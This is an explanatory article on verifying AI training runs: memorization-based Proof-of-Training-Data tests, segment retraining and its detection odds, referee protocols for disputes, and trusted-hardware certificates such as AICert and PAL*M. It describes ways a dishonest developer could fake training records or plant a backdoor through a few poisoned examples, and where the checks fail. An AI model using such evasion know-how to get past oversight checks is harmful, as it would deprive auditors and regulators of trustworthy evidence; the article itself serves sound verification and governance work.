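The score rises by 0.15. One such rise could be chance, so the Verifier samples texts from the segment and counts how many rise by more than the median for the whole training set. If the order is false, about half should. If 70 out of 100 do, the odds of that happening by chance are about 1 in 25,000, and the Verifier can be confident that the segment used many of the declared texts.

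A Prover might train on most of the texts in a segment but leave some out. To estimate how many, the Verifier looks at the texts whose scores rose least. It finds the level below which the lowest 10% of validation texts fall, then counts the share of the segment's texts below the same level:

*upper estimate of the share omitted = share of segment texts below the level / share of validation texts below the level*

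Texts that the model trained on should rarely fall so low. If only 1% do, the estimate is 1% / 10%, so at most about a tenth of the segment is missing. If the Prover secretly omitted half the texts, the model has never seen them, so about 10% of them fall below the level, along with 1% of the rest. That is 5.5% of the segment, so the estimate rises to 55%. This is slightly above the true 50% because some of the texts used in training also fall below the level.

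### The full procedure and its results

Choi and colleagues combine these tests with several from Proof-of-Learning:

1. Check that the last checkpoint matches the released weights.
2. Hash the data, compute the seed, and check the starting weights and the order.
3. For every segment, run both memorization tests on about 1% of the texts. Also check that the validation loss changes smoothly and that the weights moved about as far as in neighbouring segments.
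4. Put any segment that fails on a list for retraining, and add some others at random.
5. Retrain the listed segments. Divide the distance between the two results by the distance the weights moved during the segment, and treat a value above the tolerance as evidence of a spoof.

Step 4 needs the random segments because a Prover could add secret data throughout the run. Every segment would then show an unusually large movement, so none would stand out from its neighbours.

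The main experiment used GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens of web text. Training took 18,000 steps, slightly less than one epoch, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The average memorization score for each segment was highest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. This pattern disappeared when the comparison was repeated with a false data order. The pattern also appeared when GPT-2 trained on the same data twice.

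They then looked for the pattern in the published checkpoints of three Pythia models, which EleutherAI had trained with a documented data order. The pattern was clearer in larger models. In the smallest, with 70 million parameters, it became faint towards the end of training, while in the largest, with a billion, it was still clear in the final checkpoints. The test for omitted data also worked poorly on the smallest model but well on GPT-2 and the two larger Pythia models.

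Choi and colleagues also simulated four kinds of false transcript for GPT-2:

| What the Prover did | What the tests showed |
|---|---|
| **Glued:** joined the first half of one run to the second half of another | The weights jumped at the join, and the model showed no memory of the segments before it |
| **Interpolated:** covered such a jump with made-up intermediate checkpoints | Validation loss looked smooth, but the memorization pattern was missing |
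| **Added:** trained on undeclared data during one segment | The memorization tests found nothing. The weights moved unusually far, and retraining gave different weights |
| **Omitted:** skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment | The estimate for omitted data rose clearly, even at 5% |

The third case matters most to a regulator looking for pirated books or dangerous material. The memorization tests could not detect it because the Verifier can only score texts it has. Retraining detected both additions tested, one equal to 50% of the segment and taken from the same source, the other equal to 5% and consisting of computer code. It also detected an addition of about 3% to the training data of the smallest Pythia model. Choi and colleagues say the Verifier would probably miss a modest amount of extra data in only a few segments, because the weights would not change enough to attract attention.

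### The cost and the sampling odds

Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests take 1.3% as much computation as the original training. For each segment, the Verifier computes the loss on four samples, each equal to 1% of the segment. Computing a loss takes about a third as much work as training on the same text, so the total is 4 × 1% / 3. For Olmo 3, which would cost $2.75 million to retrain, the tests would cost about $36,000.

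The 1.3% does not include retraining any segments. Each of GPT-2's 18 segments is 5.6% of the run, so retraining three brings the total to about 18%.

Since only retraining can confirm an addition, the Verifier's chances depend heavily on how many segments it retrains. If it draws *n* of *m* segments at random and the Prover tampered with *t* of them, the probability that it draws at least one of those is

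*1 − C(m − t, n) / C(m, n)*

where *C(a, b)* is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With 18 segments, the probabilities are as follows.

| Segments with tampering | Retrain 3 (17% of the run) | Retrain 6 (33%) | Retrain 9 (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| 2 | 31% | 57% | 76% |
| 4 | 55% | 84% | 96% |
| 9 | 90% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |

Retraining three segments is a reasonable use of compute if the Prover tampered with half the run. If the Prover tampered with only one segment, the Verifier's chance of finding it is no better than the share of the run it retrains. A regulator that relied on a 17% chance of detection would need a penalty about six times the Prover's gain to deter tampering, even if it audited every model. These odds apply to tampering that leaves no visible trace, since the Verifier will retrain any segment where the weights change abruptly.

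Shorter segments make it easier to detect tampering that is spread over many steps. OPEN-1B's record has a hash for each of its 80,957 steps. If the Prover had tampered with 1% of them, a Verifier who repeated 300 random steps would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, using less than 0.4% of the training compute. But if the Prover had tampered with a single step, the same check would have less than a 0.4% chance of finding it.

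These figures hold only if retraining a segment always exposes the tampering in it. With a loose tolerance, a Verifier could retrain a tampered segment and still accept it.

### What the tests cannot catch

Choi and colleagues present Proof-of-Training-Data as an "opening proposal" and list its limits. It does not reliably detect small additions to the training data, so it cannot yet find copyright violations or the few poisoned examples that may be enough to plant a backdoor. It can also miss small direct changes to the weights, such as the edit in PoisonGPT. If training can be repeated exactly, the Verifier could expose an edit made after the last step by retraining the final segment, but the Prover could instead make the edit earlier in the run.

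A Prover may also combine several kinds of tampering, for example by omitting as much declared data as it secretly adds, so that the weights move about as far as they should. The test for omitted data is meant to catch this, but Choi and colleagues did not test every combination. They also suggest that a Prover might hide a large change by temporarily using a lower learning rate than it reports.

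The memorization effect needs more study. Srivastava and colleagues object that a model may not always do better on text it has just seen. The published tests cover language models of up to a billion parameters. The effect grew with size in that range, which is encouraging, but today's leading models are far larger, and nobody has shown that the effect holds for every training method.

Reinforcement learning is a more basic obstacle because the Prover cannot hash answers the model has not yet written. The seed therefore cannot fix the order of the training data, and uniqueness fails. The Verifier can still retrain a segment if it has a complete log of the run.

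The Prover also has to disclose its data, weights and code. Choi and colleagues suggest running the tests on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust, so that the Verifier receives only hashes and the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for treaties. The cluster must be able to repeat segments of the original run, which may require the same rare or expensive hardware that the original run used.

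If the Verifier lacks that hardware, Choi and colleagues suggest that the Prover retrain a chosen segment and save checkpoints at shorter intervals. The Verifier then picks one of the shorter segments and repeats the request until the segment is small enough to check on its own machines.

### Settling a dispute with one small calculation

Narrowing the search in the same way can settle a disagreement between two parties who have both carried out the whole training run. Srivastava and colleagues describe a client who pays a company to train a model, later becomes suspicious, and asks an auditor to repeat the training. If the results differ, a judge has to decide whether the company or the auditor is right, but has the resources to repeat only a small part of the training.

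The trainer and the auditor each arrange the hashes of their checkpoints in a Merkle tree, so a single hash at the top stands for the whole run. If the top hashes match, the runs were identical. If they differ, the two sides compare hashes one level at a time, following the branch that contains the first difference, until they find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. The judge can then repeat the training between that checkpoint and the one before it. A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash in time loses the case, and the judge can penalise an auditor who raised a false alarm.

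*Verde*, by Arun and colleagues, makes the final calculation much smaller. In their setting, a client hires two or more trainers to do the same job, and a referee with little computing power steps in if the results differ. Suppose that two trainers disagree about a run of 8,000 steps, and that one of them made a false calculation at step 5,117:

1. Each trainer has saved 20 checkpoints, one every 400 steps. The hashes match at step 4,800 and differ at step 5,200.
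2. Both repeat those 400 steps and save a checkpoint every 20 steps. The hashes match at step 5,100 and differ at step 5,120.
3. Both repeat those 20 steps and hash each one. The hashes match after step 5,116 and differ after step 5,117.
4. Both list the individual operations in step 5,117, such as matrix multiplications, with hashes of the inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation on which the lists differ.
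5. If the trainers disagree about which operation comes next or what its inputs are, the referee can settle this from the model's specification and the earlier hashes. If they agree on the inputs but not on the output, it carries out that one operation itself.

Each trainer repeats 420 steps, or about 5% of the run. With 100 checkpoints at each level instead of 20, the extra work falls to about 1%, but the storage needed for the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters rises from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes. Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

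The procedure identifies the honest trainer if there is one. If all the trainers are dishonest, the referee exposes all but one of them and accepts the last one's false result. The client therefore has to hire trainers who are unlikely to collude or share faults, as they might if they rented machines in the same data centre.

Honest trainers must also get identical results, since even slight noise would look like a disagreement. Srivastava and colleagues achieve this with their rounding log, and Arun and colleagues with RepOps. The referee can then find a specific operation that one side calculated incorrectly, which is a much firmer verdict than a distance test can give.

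Dispute procedures still require someone to pay for the second run. They suit a client who can pay two trainers, but a regulator examining a finished model has to find someone to repeat the training. Gensyn's plan to have volunteers check OPEN-1B partly solves this, because anyone who finds a mismatch can ask a referee to confirm it. A single honest volunteer can expose a false step, but only if they happen to check that step.

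### Proposals from 2026

Some recent proposals change when the Prover commits to its checkpoints and how many it must keep. In *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking deep-learning experiments, the Prover combines the hashes of each epoch's checkpoints in a Merkle tree and publishes the top hash before a random draw selects the segments to retrain. The Prover therefore cannot adjust a transcript to the draw, which addresses one of the weaknesses that Fang and colleagues found.

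After the draw, the Prover can save space by deleting the checkpoints that were not selected. For a model with 8 billion parameters in 32-bit numbers, a checkpoint with everything needed to resume training takes about 96 gigabytes, so keeping 800 of them would take about 77 terabytes. But after the deletion, an auditor who becomes suspicious a year later can examine only the selected segments. Many language models go through their data only about once, so their developers would have to keep every checkpoint until the end of training or commit to them more often than once per epoch.

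*OVIG* (2026) has the Prover commit to a single sequence of training states, including the information needed to resume training. Each state is the end of one segment and the start of the next, so the Prover cannot change the weights between two segments that each pass the check. The segment length is adjustable, and longer segments need fewer saved states but locate a problem less precisely.

*Training Witnesses* (2026) combines retraining with evidence from the machine that did the training. The Verifier first checks a signed attestation that a known version of the training software started the record. It then hashes the final weights and checks that the hash appears in the record, so that the Prover cannot pair a genuine record with a different model. Finally, it repeats selected steps to confirm that they follow the declared training method.

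## Certificates from trusted hardware

An attestation identifies the software that a machine loaded, and it can also include values that the software reported. If those values include hashes of the training data and the final weights, the attestation can serve as a certificate for the training run. The Verifier then checks a signature instead of repeating the training. Hardware noise no longer matters, because the certificate covers the original run. The data can also stay private, since the certificate contains only hashes. But the Verifier has to trust the hardware and its manufacturer. The largest published example of training from scratch with such a certificate is a 124-million-parameter model trained on a single GPU.

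### Measured boot

A dishonest Prover could modify the software that issues the certificates, so the Verifier first needs evidence of which software was running. This evidence can come from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records hashes of what a machine loads and signs the record. Most servers already have a TPM, according to Aguirre and Millet.

The recording happens while the machine starts. Each program hashes the next one, reports the hash to the TPM, and only then starts it. Engineers call this procedure measured boot and each hash a measurement. The TPM combines the measurements in a register that software cannot overwrite. Software can only extend the register, by this rule:

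*new = H(old ‖ measurement)*

Here *H* is a hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. The following example has three steps and starts from zero. (The hashes are invented and shortened.)

| Step | What the machine is about to start | Measurement | New value of the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bootloader | b41c… | H(0000… ‖ b41c…) = 5e07… |
| 2 | Operating system | 27da… | H(5e07… ‖ 27da…) = c983… |
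| 3 | Training program | 90f6… | H(c983… ‖ 90f6…) = 1b2e… |

To check the machine, the Verifier sends it a random number. The TPM returns this number and the register's value, signed with a key that never leaves the TPM. The random number shows that the answer is not a copy of an old one. The machine also sends its list of measurements. The Verifier repeats the three calculations, confirms that the final result is 1b2e…, and checks that each measurement belongs to a software version it accepts.

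Suppose the Prover has altered the operating system to report a false hash for the training program. The bootloader hashes the altered system before starting it, so the register no longer contains c983… after step 2. To get back to 1b2e…, the Prover would have to find a third measurement that produces that value, which nobody can do in practice. Leaving out a step or changing the order also changes the result. No earlier program measures the first one, so the Verifier has to trust that part of the firmware.

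### AICert

Mithril Security, the start-up behind PoisonGPT, applied this method to model training with support from the Future of Life Institute. The result was AICert, a free tool released in 2024. Millet, in *AICert v1.0*, and Aguirre and Millet describe how it produces a certificate for a fine-tuned model:

1. The developer writes a configuration file for Axolotl, an open-source program for fine-tuning language models. The file sets out the training procedure.
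2. A machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud starts up, and its TPM records the firmware, the bootloader and the critical system files.
3. AICert hashes the training code, the procedure and the data.
4. After training, it hashes the new weights and adds the result to the TPM's registers, which now cover both the inputs and the output.
5. The TPM signs the record with its attestation key. The developer publishes the signed record with the model as a certificate.

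A Verifier who has the weights and the data can hash them and compare the hashes with those in the certificate. This would expose the false manifest that left out the pirated books. With AICert, the training software reports which data it read, and the developer cannot change that software without changing the measurements.

Aguirre and Millet acknowledge that this first version works only for fine-tuning on Azure with data that is publicly available online. No third party has audited it, and nobody has tested how well it resists attack. They call the certificates "unforgeable", which is a strong claim for an unaudited tool. Mithril Security's documentation, *Welcome to AICert!*, warns against using it in production and says that outsiders need to inspect AICert itself, from its choice of operating system to the program that runs the training code. It also says that AICert does not slow training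 down, but gives no measurements.

Aguirre and Millet say they created AICert to make use of GPUs, but the documentation lists "single and multi-GPU support" among features still to come.

AICert uses a virtual TPM, which the cloud provider, Microsoft, supplies as software. The Verifier therefore has to trust Microsoft as well as the measurements. More generally, measured boot records what a machine loaded but does not stop someone who controls the machine from changing its memory afterwards.

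### Isolating the processor and the GPU

A trusted execution environment (TEE) addresses this weakness. It is a part of a processor that is isolated from the machine's operator and can produce attestations. Intel's older version, SGX, isolates part of a single program. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate an entire virtual machine, including its operating system, so developers can run their training software without rewriting it. The processor encrypts the memory of this confidential virtual machine with keys the operator does not have.

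When the operator starts a confidential virtual machine on Intel TDX, the processor's trusted software measures it. The virtual machine can later request a report containing this measurement and any data the machine supplies. The processor authenticates the report with a secret key, and an Intel program in a separate isolated area checks and signs it. Anyone can then verify the signature with Intel's public keys.

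Language models also need GPUs, and NVIDIA extended this protection to them with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. A GPU in confidential mode encrypts its traffic with the virtual machine and blocks outside access to its protected memory. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that each GPU contains a private signing key, fused into the chip during manufacture. The GPU uses this key to sign a report on its state, and an NVIDIA service compares the report with known good values.

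These attestations normally describe the state of the machine before work begins. Companies use them to decide whether to send it secret data or decryption keys. *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a report is hard to relate to the finished model. It typically covers the training program but not the dataset, which may not be available yet, and it does not cover the final weights. An auditor with only this report would have to rerun the training to find out which weights it produces. To bind the weights to the data, the software inside the TEE must also hash both during the run.

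### From Laminator to PAL\*M

Laminator was an early system that did this. According to Asokan's *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, it trained models inside an SGX enclave, an isolated part of a program, and issued a certificate containing hashes of the data, the settings, the model's architecture and the final weights. Issuing the certificate took at most 0.32% of the running time for small classifiers of tables, images and text. But Laminator ran only on CPUs, which are too slow for language models, and all its computation had to stay inside the enclave.

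The same research group then developed a system for language models. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, combine a confidential virtual machine on Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100. A training run with PAL\*M works as follows:

1. A client asks the Prover to train a model. It sends the inputs or says where to find them, along with a challenge, such as a random number.
2. The virtual machine loads the inputs and hashes them.
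3. It trains the model on the GPU and obtains the GPU's attestation.
4. It hashes the finished weights.
5. It places the name of the operation, the challenge and all the hashes in the TDX report, which Intel's software then signs.
6. The client passes the signed report to anyone who wants to check it. A Verifier does not need to have been involved in the training or to contact the Prover.

The certificate covers different items depending on the operation:

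| | Training from scratch | Fine-tuning or quantization |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Hash of the architecture | Hashes of the existing weights and any existing adapter |
| Data | Hash of the training dataset | Hash of the dataset, if the operation uses one |
| Tokenizer | Hash | Hash |
| Settings | Hash | Hashes of the settings and the type of operation |
| Result | Hash of the trained weights | Hash of the new weights |
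| GPU | GPU attestation | GPU attestation |

This list omits the training code because the code is part of the virtual machine, which the processor measures separately. In the notation *W = Train(D, C, M, s, h)*, the certificate therefore covers the weights, the data, the code and the settings. It covers the seed *s* only if the settings include it. The certificate does not need to record the hardware noise *h*, because the Verifier does not try to reproduce the weights.

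The GPU's attestation describes its firmware, driver and configuration. Before the run, the GPU and the virtual machine agree on a session key. The key ties all their later communication to the GPU that produced the attestation, so the operator cannot present a genuine H100 and then train on another device. If the operator connects an ordinary GPU from the start, the certificate lacks a GPU attestation and the Verifier rejects it.

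Chantasantitam and colleagues checked their protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for logical flaws in security protocols. They confirmed that someone who controls the host machine and the network cannot forge a certificate, reuse an old one or secretly change the inputs. They treated the virtual machine and the GPU as one trusted unit and left out physical attacks and side channels (leaks through signals such as timing or power use).

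### Hashing data that arrives in random order

The simplest way to certify a dataset is to load it into the virtual machine's protected memory and hash it once. The operator cannot change it after that. But many training datasets are too large to fit in memory. The Pile, a public text dataset, is over 800 gigabytes, while the virtual machine in the PAL\*M tests had 128 gigabytes of memory. Training programs therefore often leave the data on disk and fetch each record when the program needs it, a technique called memory mapping.

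The operator controls the disk, so if the virtual machine hashed the whole dataset before training, the operator could then replace some records before the training program read them. PAL\*M avoids this by hashing each record as the program reads it.

An ordinary running hash, like the one in a TPM, depends on the order of its inputs. Training programs usually read records in random order, so two honest runs on the same dataset would produce different hashes, and the Verifier could not compare either with a known value. PAL\*M instead uses a multiset hash, which gives the same result in any order:

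*MSH(M) = ∏ h(b)^(M_b)*

In this formula, *M* is the collection of records the program read, not the settings. The function *h* turns a record *b* into a number, and *M_b* is how many times the program read that record. The software multiplies these numbers together and keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime. It can do this one record at a time, so it needs to store only one value.

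For a small example, suppose the prime is 101 (the prototype's has 2,048 bits) and *h* turns three records into 7, 12 and 30. Their product is 2,520, which leaves a remainder of 96 when divided by 101. Reading the records in any other order also gives 96. If the program goes through the data twice, each exponent is 2, and the result is the remainder of 96², which is 25. The Verifier therefore needs to know how many times training went through the data.

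This hash alone would not reveal whether the operator had swapped records 1 and 2 when the program requested them. The product would stay the same, but the order of training would change, which can affect properties such as a model's fairness. PAL\*M therefore joins each record to the index the program requested before hashing it. In the example, 7 now stands for "record A at position 1" and 12 for "record B at position 2". If the operator swaps the records, the program hashes "B at position 1" and "A at position 2", which might give 55 and 20. The final result is then 74 instead of 96.

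The index gives a record's place in the dataset, not the step at which training used it, so the certificate shows which records the program read and how often, but not in what order. The attested software chooses the order, and a Verifier can determine it only if the hashed settings include the seed. Without the seed, the Verifier also cannot check for the tampered randomness that Goldwasser and colleagues warn about.

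Multiset hashes create a practical problem because dataset publishers usually release ordinary hashes. Chantasantitam and colleagues solve it with a separate certificate, for which the virtual machine computes both kinds of hash from the same data. Another certificate covers preprocessing, such as splitting text into tokens, which changes the data and therefore its hash. A Verifier can connect the certificates by matching their hashes. For example, the output hash in the preprocessing certificate should match the input hash in the training certificate. Asokan describes extending this chain through training and fine-tuning to the answers a model gives users.

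### What the measurements cost

The main test trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on BookCorpus, a collection of text from unpublished novels. It compared training with and without PAL\*M's hashing and attestation:

| GPT-2 training | Data in memory | Data on disk |
|---|---|---|
| Time without PAL\*M | 401.60 min | 401.20 min |
| Time with PAL\*M | 401.65 min | 425.03 min |
| Time spent hashing | 2.27 s | 23.86 min |
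| Time spent on attestation | 1.11 s | 0.96 s |
| Memory used for the data | 2.74 GB | 0.04 GB |
| Increase over the time without PAL\*M | 0.01% | 5.9% |

The attestation itself takes about a second. When the data is on disk, almost all the extra time comes from the multiset hash, which requires arithmetic with very large numbers for every record.

For fine-tuning, the team trained adapters for three language models on about 52,000 pairs of instructions and responses. The increase was smaller than for GPT-2 when the data was on disk:

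| Model | Location of the data | Time without PAL\*M | Time with PAL\*M | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Memory | 268.30 min | 268.81 min | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Disk | 258.07 min | 261.74 min | 1.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Memory | 325.29 min | 325.61 min | 0.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Disk | 361.82 min | 369.56 min | 2.1% |
| Phi-4-Mini | Memory | 169.65 min | 169.93 min | 0.2% |
| Phi-4-Mini | Disk | 168.16 min | 170.48 min | 1.4% |

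The increases in both tables are relative to the time without PAL\*M. Chantasantitam and colleagues instead report the extra time as a share of the total, which makes large overheads look smaller. The difference hardly matters for training, but it does for quick operations. Computing statistics about a dataset on disk took 577 minutes instead of 332. They give the overhead as 42.5%, although the operation took 74% longer. (For Phi-4-Mini with data on disk, they report 2.27%, which does not match their own times under either method.)

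Certifying dataset statistics has a high relative overhead because hashing takes roughly 2.5 milliseconds per record, regardless of what the program does with the record. Computing the statistics takes only 3.75 milliseconds per record, compared with 43 for training GPT-2 and 311 for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. Asokan notes that these certificates are needed only once per dataset.

The time spent hashing should therefore matter even less for larger models. If each record contained 1,024 tokens, as in the GPT-2 test, hashing the data for the first stage of Olmo 3's training would take about 3,600 hours on one processor core. A developer could divide this work among many cores, and it would be a tiny part of the total computation for training.

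These results leave out any slowdown from the TEE itself (TDX and the GPU's confidential mode), because the times without PAL\*M come from the same confidential virtual machine with only the hashing and attestation removed. A developer deciding whether to produce certificates would have to add that slowdown to the reported figures.

### How many GPUs the hardware can protect

All the PAL\*M tests used one GPU, but developers train large language models on hundreds or thousands. Sources from 2026 disagree about whether confidential computing works on more than one GPU. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) states that current GPU versions of confidential computing do not support multi-GPU workloads. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, June 2026) reports tests with eight GPUs.

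In its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA (2025) says that the full confidential mode allowed only one GPU per virtual machine on both Hopper and the newer Blackwell generation, a limit it called temporary. Hopper had a second mode, Protected PCIe, which placed eight GPUs in one confidential virtual machine but left the traffic between them unencrypted. According to NVIDIA, attestation in this mode covers both the GPUs and the switches that connect them.

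Full protection for several GPUs came later. In a thread on its developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, NVIDIA said an upcoming release would encrypt the links between Blackwell B200 GPUs, and a user later reported that eight-GPU systems were working. NVIDIA now lists support for up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs with encrypted links.

Ansari's statement comes from an earlier report by other researchers, who noted that NVIDIA had suggested adding multi-GPU support in its next generation. The statement was too broad even for Hopper, which has a Protected PCIe mode, and it does not hold for Blackwell.

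| Hardware | GPUs protected together | Traffic between the GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, full confidential mode | 1 | None |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe mode | 8 | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell B200 and B300 | Up to 8 | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Encrypted |

The last row refers to a rack-sized system that NVIDIA announced at the CES trade show in January 2026. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the system's 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs as one security domain, and VentureBeat calls it the first system to offer this protection across a whole rack. Neither source gives results for training.

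Asad and Grunseid compared training with and without confidential computing on the same machine with eight B200s. With confidential computing, training a 41-billion-parameter model took 13% longer in a 16-bit format and 24% longer in an 8-bit format. Training a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion parameters took 11% longer. They attribute the whole slowdown to encrypting the traffic between GPUs, since the calculations ran as fast as before. Both work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, but a slowdown above 10% is an unfavorable result for its technology.

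NVIDIA's claim that confidential computing preserves up to 98% of normal performance applies to inference, not to training, where GPUs exchange far more data. When developers split each layer's calculations across several GPUs, the GPUs must combine their results for every layer at every step.

### Training on many machines

Eight GPUs are enough to fine-tune many models, but not to train a large one in a reasonable time. Olmo 3 would take more than two years to train on 72 H100s, though Rubin GPUs should be considerably faster. The largest runs therefore need many protected machines working together.

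A developer can give each machine its own confidential virtual machine and encrypt the network traffic between them, but this slows data transfer between GPUs on different machines. Clusters normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write a GPU's memory directly. NVIDIA's 2025 release notes list this feature as incompatible with confidential computing, and Asad and Grunseid found it still blocked in 2026. Without it, data has to travel from one GPU to its CPU, across the network to another CPU, and then to the other GPU. On Asad and Grunseid's machine, the encrypted connection between a CPU and a GPU carried about 10 gigabytes per second, and using more processor threads did not make it faster.

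They did not measure how much this would slow training across several machines. An emerging standard called TDISP could remove the detour by letting a confidential virtual machine take secure control of both the GPU and the network card, but the hardware and software they tested did not yet support it.

The certificates from different machines also have to be combined. Multiset hashes make this easy for the data, because multiplying the hashes of each machine's share of the records gives the hash of the whole dataset. It is harder to show that every machine used the correct intermediate results from all the others, and that no faulty or dishonest machine took part. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave certificates for distributed training to future work.

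VerifiableFL, by Guo and colleagues, connects several machines, but only for federated learning, where several organisations, such as banks that want to detect fraud, jointly train one model while keeping their data on their own machines. In each round, every organisation trains the model on its own data and sends an update to a central party, which combines the updates. A malicious participant could skip a required step, such as removing personal information, without the others knowing.

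In VerifiableFL, the hardware signs a record of each operation, with hashes of its input, code and output. An auditor links these records into a graph that leads from the original datasets through every round to the final model. If one organisation skipped the privacy step in the third round, the graph would show that its training used data that had not passed through the approved program.

VerifiableFL also needs less from the hardware than PAL\*M does. Its "exclaves" protect the computation from interference but do not keep it secret. Reading an exclave's memory does not help anyone forge a record, because the signing key stays in separate hardware that no software can read. The full design requires small changes to the processor's proprietary hardware, so Guo and colleagues built a prototype with slightly weaker security on AMD's existing SEV-SNP, using its virtual TPM. The prototype reduced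 training speed by less than 12% compared with unprotected training.

The same approach would be harder to apply to a GPU cluster training a large language model. The GPUs exchange data at every step, so recording each exchange would produce far more records than in federated learning, where participants exchange updates once per round, after a long stretch of local training.

### The largest attested run

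A model trained in confidential mode does not automatically have a certificate. Asad and Grunseid trained the largest models in these tests, and their results show that the hardware can run such training with a tolerable slowdown. However, they measured only speed, not attestation, and did not produce a certificate binding the weights to the data.

The largest published training runs with a certificate appear to be those of Chantasantitam and colleagues. They trained GPT-2 from scratch, and their largest fine-tuned model was Llama-3.1-8B, for which they trained only an adapter. The GPT-2 run took about seven GPU-hours with the data on disk. Olmo 3, a mid-sized model by current standards, took about 200,000 times as many GPU-hours. A company may have certified a larger run without publishing it, but a Verifier today could not cite a public example close to the size of a leading model.

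The evidence is better for fine-tuning because many companies adapt an existing model on a single machine, which is close to what the PAL\*M tests did. A certificate for such a run binds the new weights to the fine-tuning data and to the hash of the starting model, but does not cover how someone else trained that starting model.

### Models trained without attestation

A developer cannot obtain a training certificate for a model it has already trained outside a TEE. Software inside a TEE can hash the finished weights, and it can certify a benchmark score or further fine-tuning. But it was not running during the original training, so it has no record of the data that produced the weights. To get a training certificate, the developer would have to repeat the training inside the TEE.

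Planning for a certificate before training is therefore much cheaper. If the slowdown of 10% to 13% on eight GPUs also applied to a large cluster, confidential training would have added roughly $300,000 to the $2.75 million cost of Olmo 3. A developer that decided to get a certificate only after release would have to pay about $3.1 million for a second run. Confidential training across many machines could well cost more than these estimates, but nobody has published measurements.

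The second run also normally produces different weights, and its certificate covers only those weights. The developer could release them as a new version, but users would have to test that version and switch to it. The certificate would cover the original file only if the second run reproduced it bit for bit.

Confidential mode could make such a match harder. Asad and Grunseid report that it blocks a feature some kernels use to combine results from several GPUs, so those kernels have to use another method. It also makes GPU timers unreliable, so software that tests several kernels to find the fastest can pick the wrong one. Either change could alter the order of additions and therefore the weights, so the developer would need to use the same deterministic kernels in both runs. A certified repetition of an older model such as LLaMA 65B would also have to run on a different type of GPU, because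 Meta trained it on A100s, which predate NVIDIA's confidential mode.

If a developer can repeat its training exactly and has kept its checkpoints, it could divide the work among many protected machines. Each machine would load one checkpoint, including everything needed to resume training, repeat the next segment and certify the hashes of the segment's starting and ending checkpoints. Each ending hash would have to match the next segment's starting hash. Because the checkpoints already exist, the machines could work at the same time and would not need fast connections to one another. This would avoid the problem of training across machines, but it would still require a full second run. A single machine would have to reproduce the arithmetic of the original cluster, as OPEN-1B's audit tool is designed to do. There appears to be no published attempt to do this inside a TEE.

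## Where trust in the hardware can fail

With a hardware certificate, the Verifier does not have to repeat a training run, but it must trust the companies that make and run the machine instead of the Prover. This is reasonable if the Prover rents the machine from someone else, but not if the Prover owns it and so has physical access to it. Since 2025, researchers with physical access to Intel servers have forged attestations using equipment that cost less than $1,000.

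### Whom the Verifier has to trust

A Verifier who accepts a certificate relies on up to four parties:

| Party | What the Verifier relies on it to do |
|---|---|
| Chip makers (Intel or AMD for the processor, NVIDIA for the GPU) | Make the isolation work as described, keep their signing keys secret, and vouch only for genuine chips |
| Firmware authors | Write low-level software that an attacker cannot subvert |
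| Cloud operator, if it supplies a virtual TPM | Record and sign the true measurements |
| Publisher of the reference hashes | State correctly which hash belongs to which software or dataset |

A chip maker could forge any certificate, because every signature traces back to its root key. Someone might also steal the keys or obtain them through a court order. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep root key material for every processor they ship, though the author concedes that this is speculative. The essay's author works for Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses TEEs.

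Firmware flaws are a more ordinary risk. Google reviewed Intel's TDX module, the trusted software that measures confidential virtual machines, and found five vulnerabilities and 35 lesser weaknesses, according to Windows Report's *Intel TDX Gets Major Security Upgrade Following Google Collaboration*. Intel fixed all five. In August 2026, Intel disclosed more flaws in the module and rated them high in severity (Intel, 2026). A flaw in AMD processors could let a machine's administrator load malicious microcode, the code that controls the processor's basic operations. AMD made the fix visible in the attestation report, so a Verifier can reject reports from machines that lack it.

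On Azure, the TDX measurement covers a layer of Microsoft's software, which runs the virtual TPM that records what the customer's machine loads. Microsoft has published the source code for this layer, but outsiders cannot confirm that the running version was built from that code.

The Verifier also needs to know which hashes to expect. Intel can confirm that a virtual machine with a certain measurement ran on a genuine processor, but not that the software inside it recorded the training data accurately. Somebody has to read that software and publish its hash. If only the Prover does this, the Verifier has to take the Prover's word. Reproducible builds largely solve this problem if the source code is public. Google signs and publishes the startup firmware for its confidential virtual machines but does not publish the source code. A customer can therefore confirm that the firmware is what Google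 intended, but cannot easily find out what it does.

### The claim that no third party is needed

Aguirre and Millet argue that modern hardware can certify training "without relying on a trusted third party". This is true in that nobody has to watch the run and the chip maker needs to know nothing about the model. But AICert still requires trusting Microsoft's virtual TPM, and PAL\*M requires trusting Intel and NVIDIA. The cryptography proves that someone with a certain key signed the record, but not that the key's owner is honest or that nobody else has a copy.

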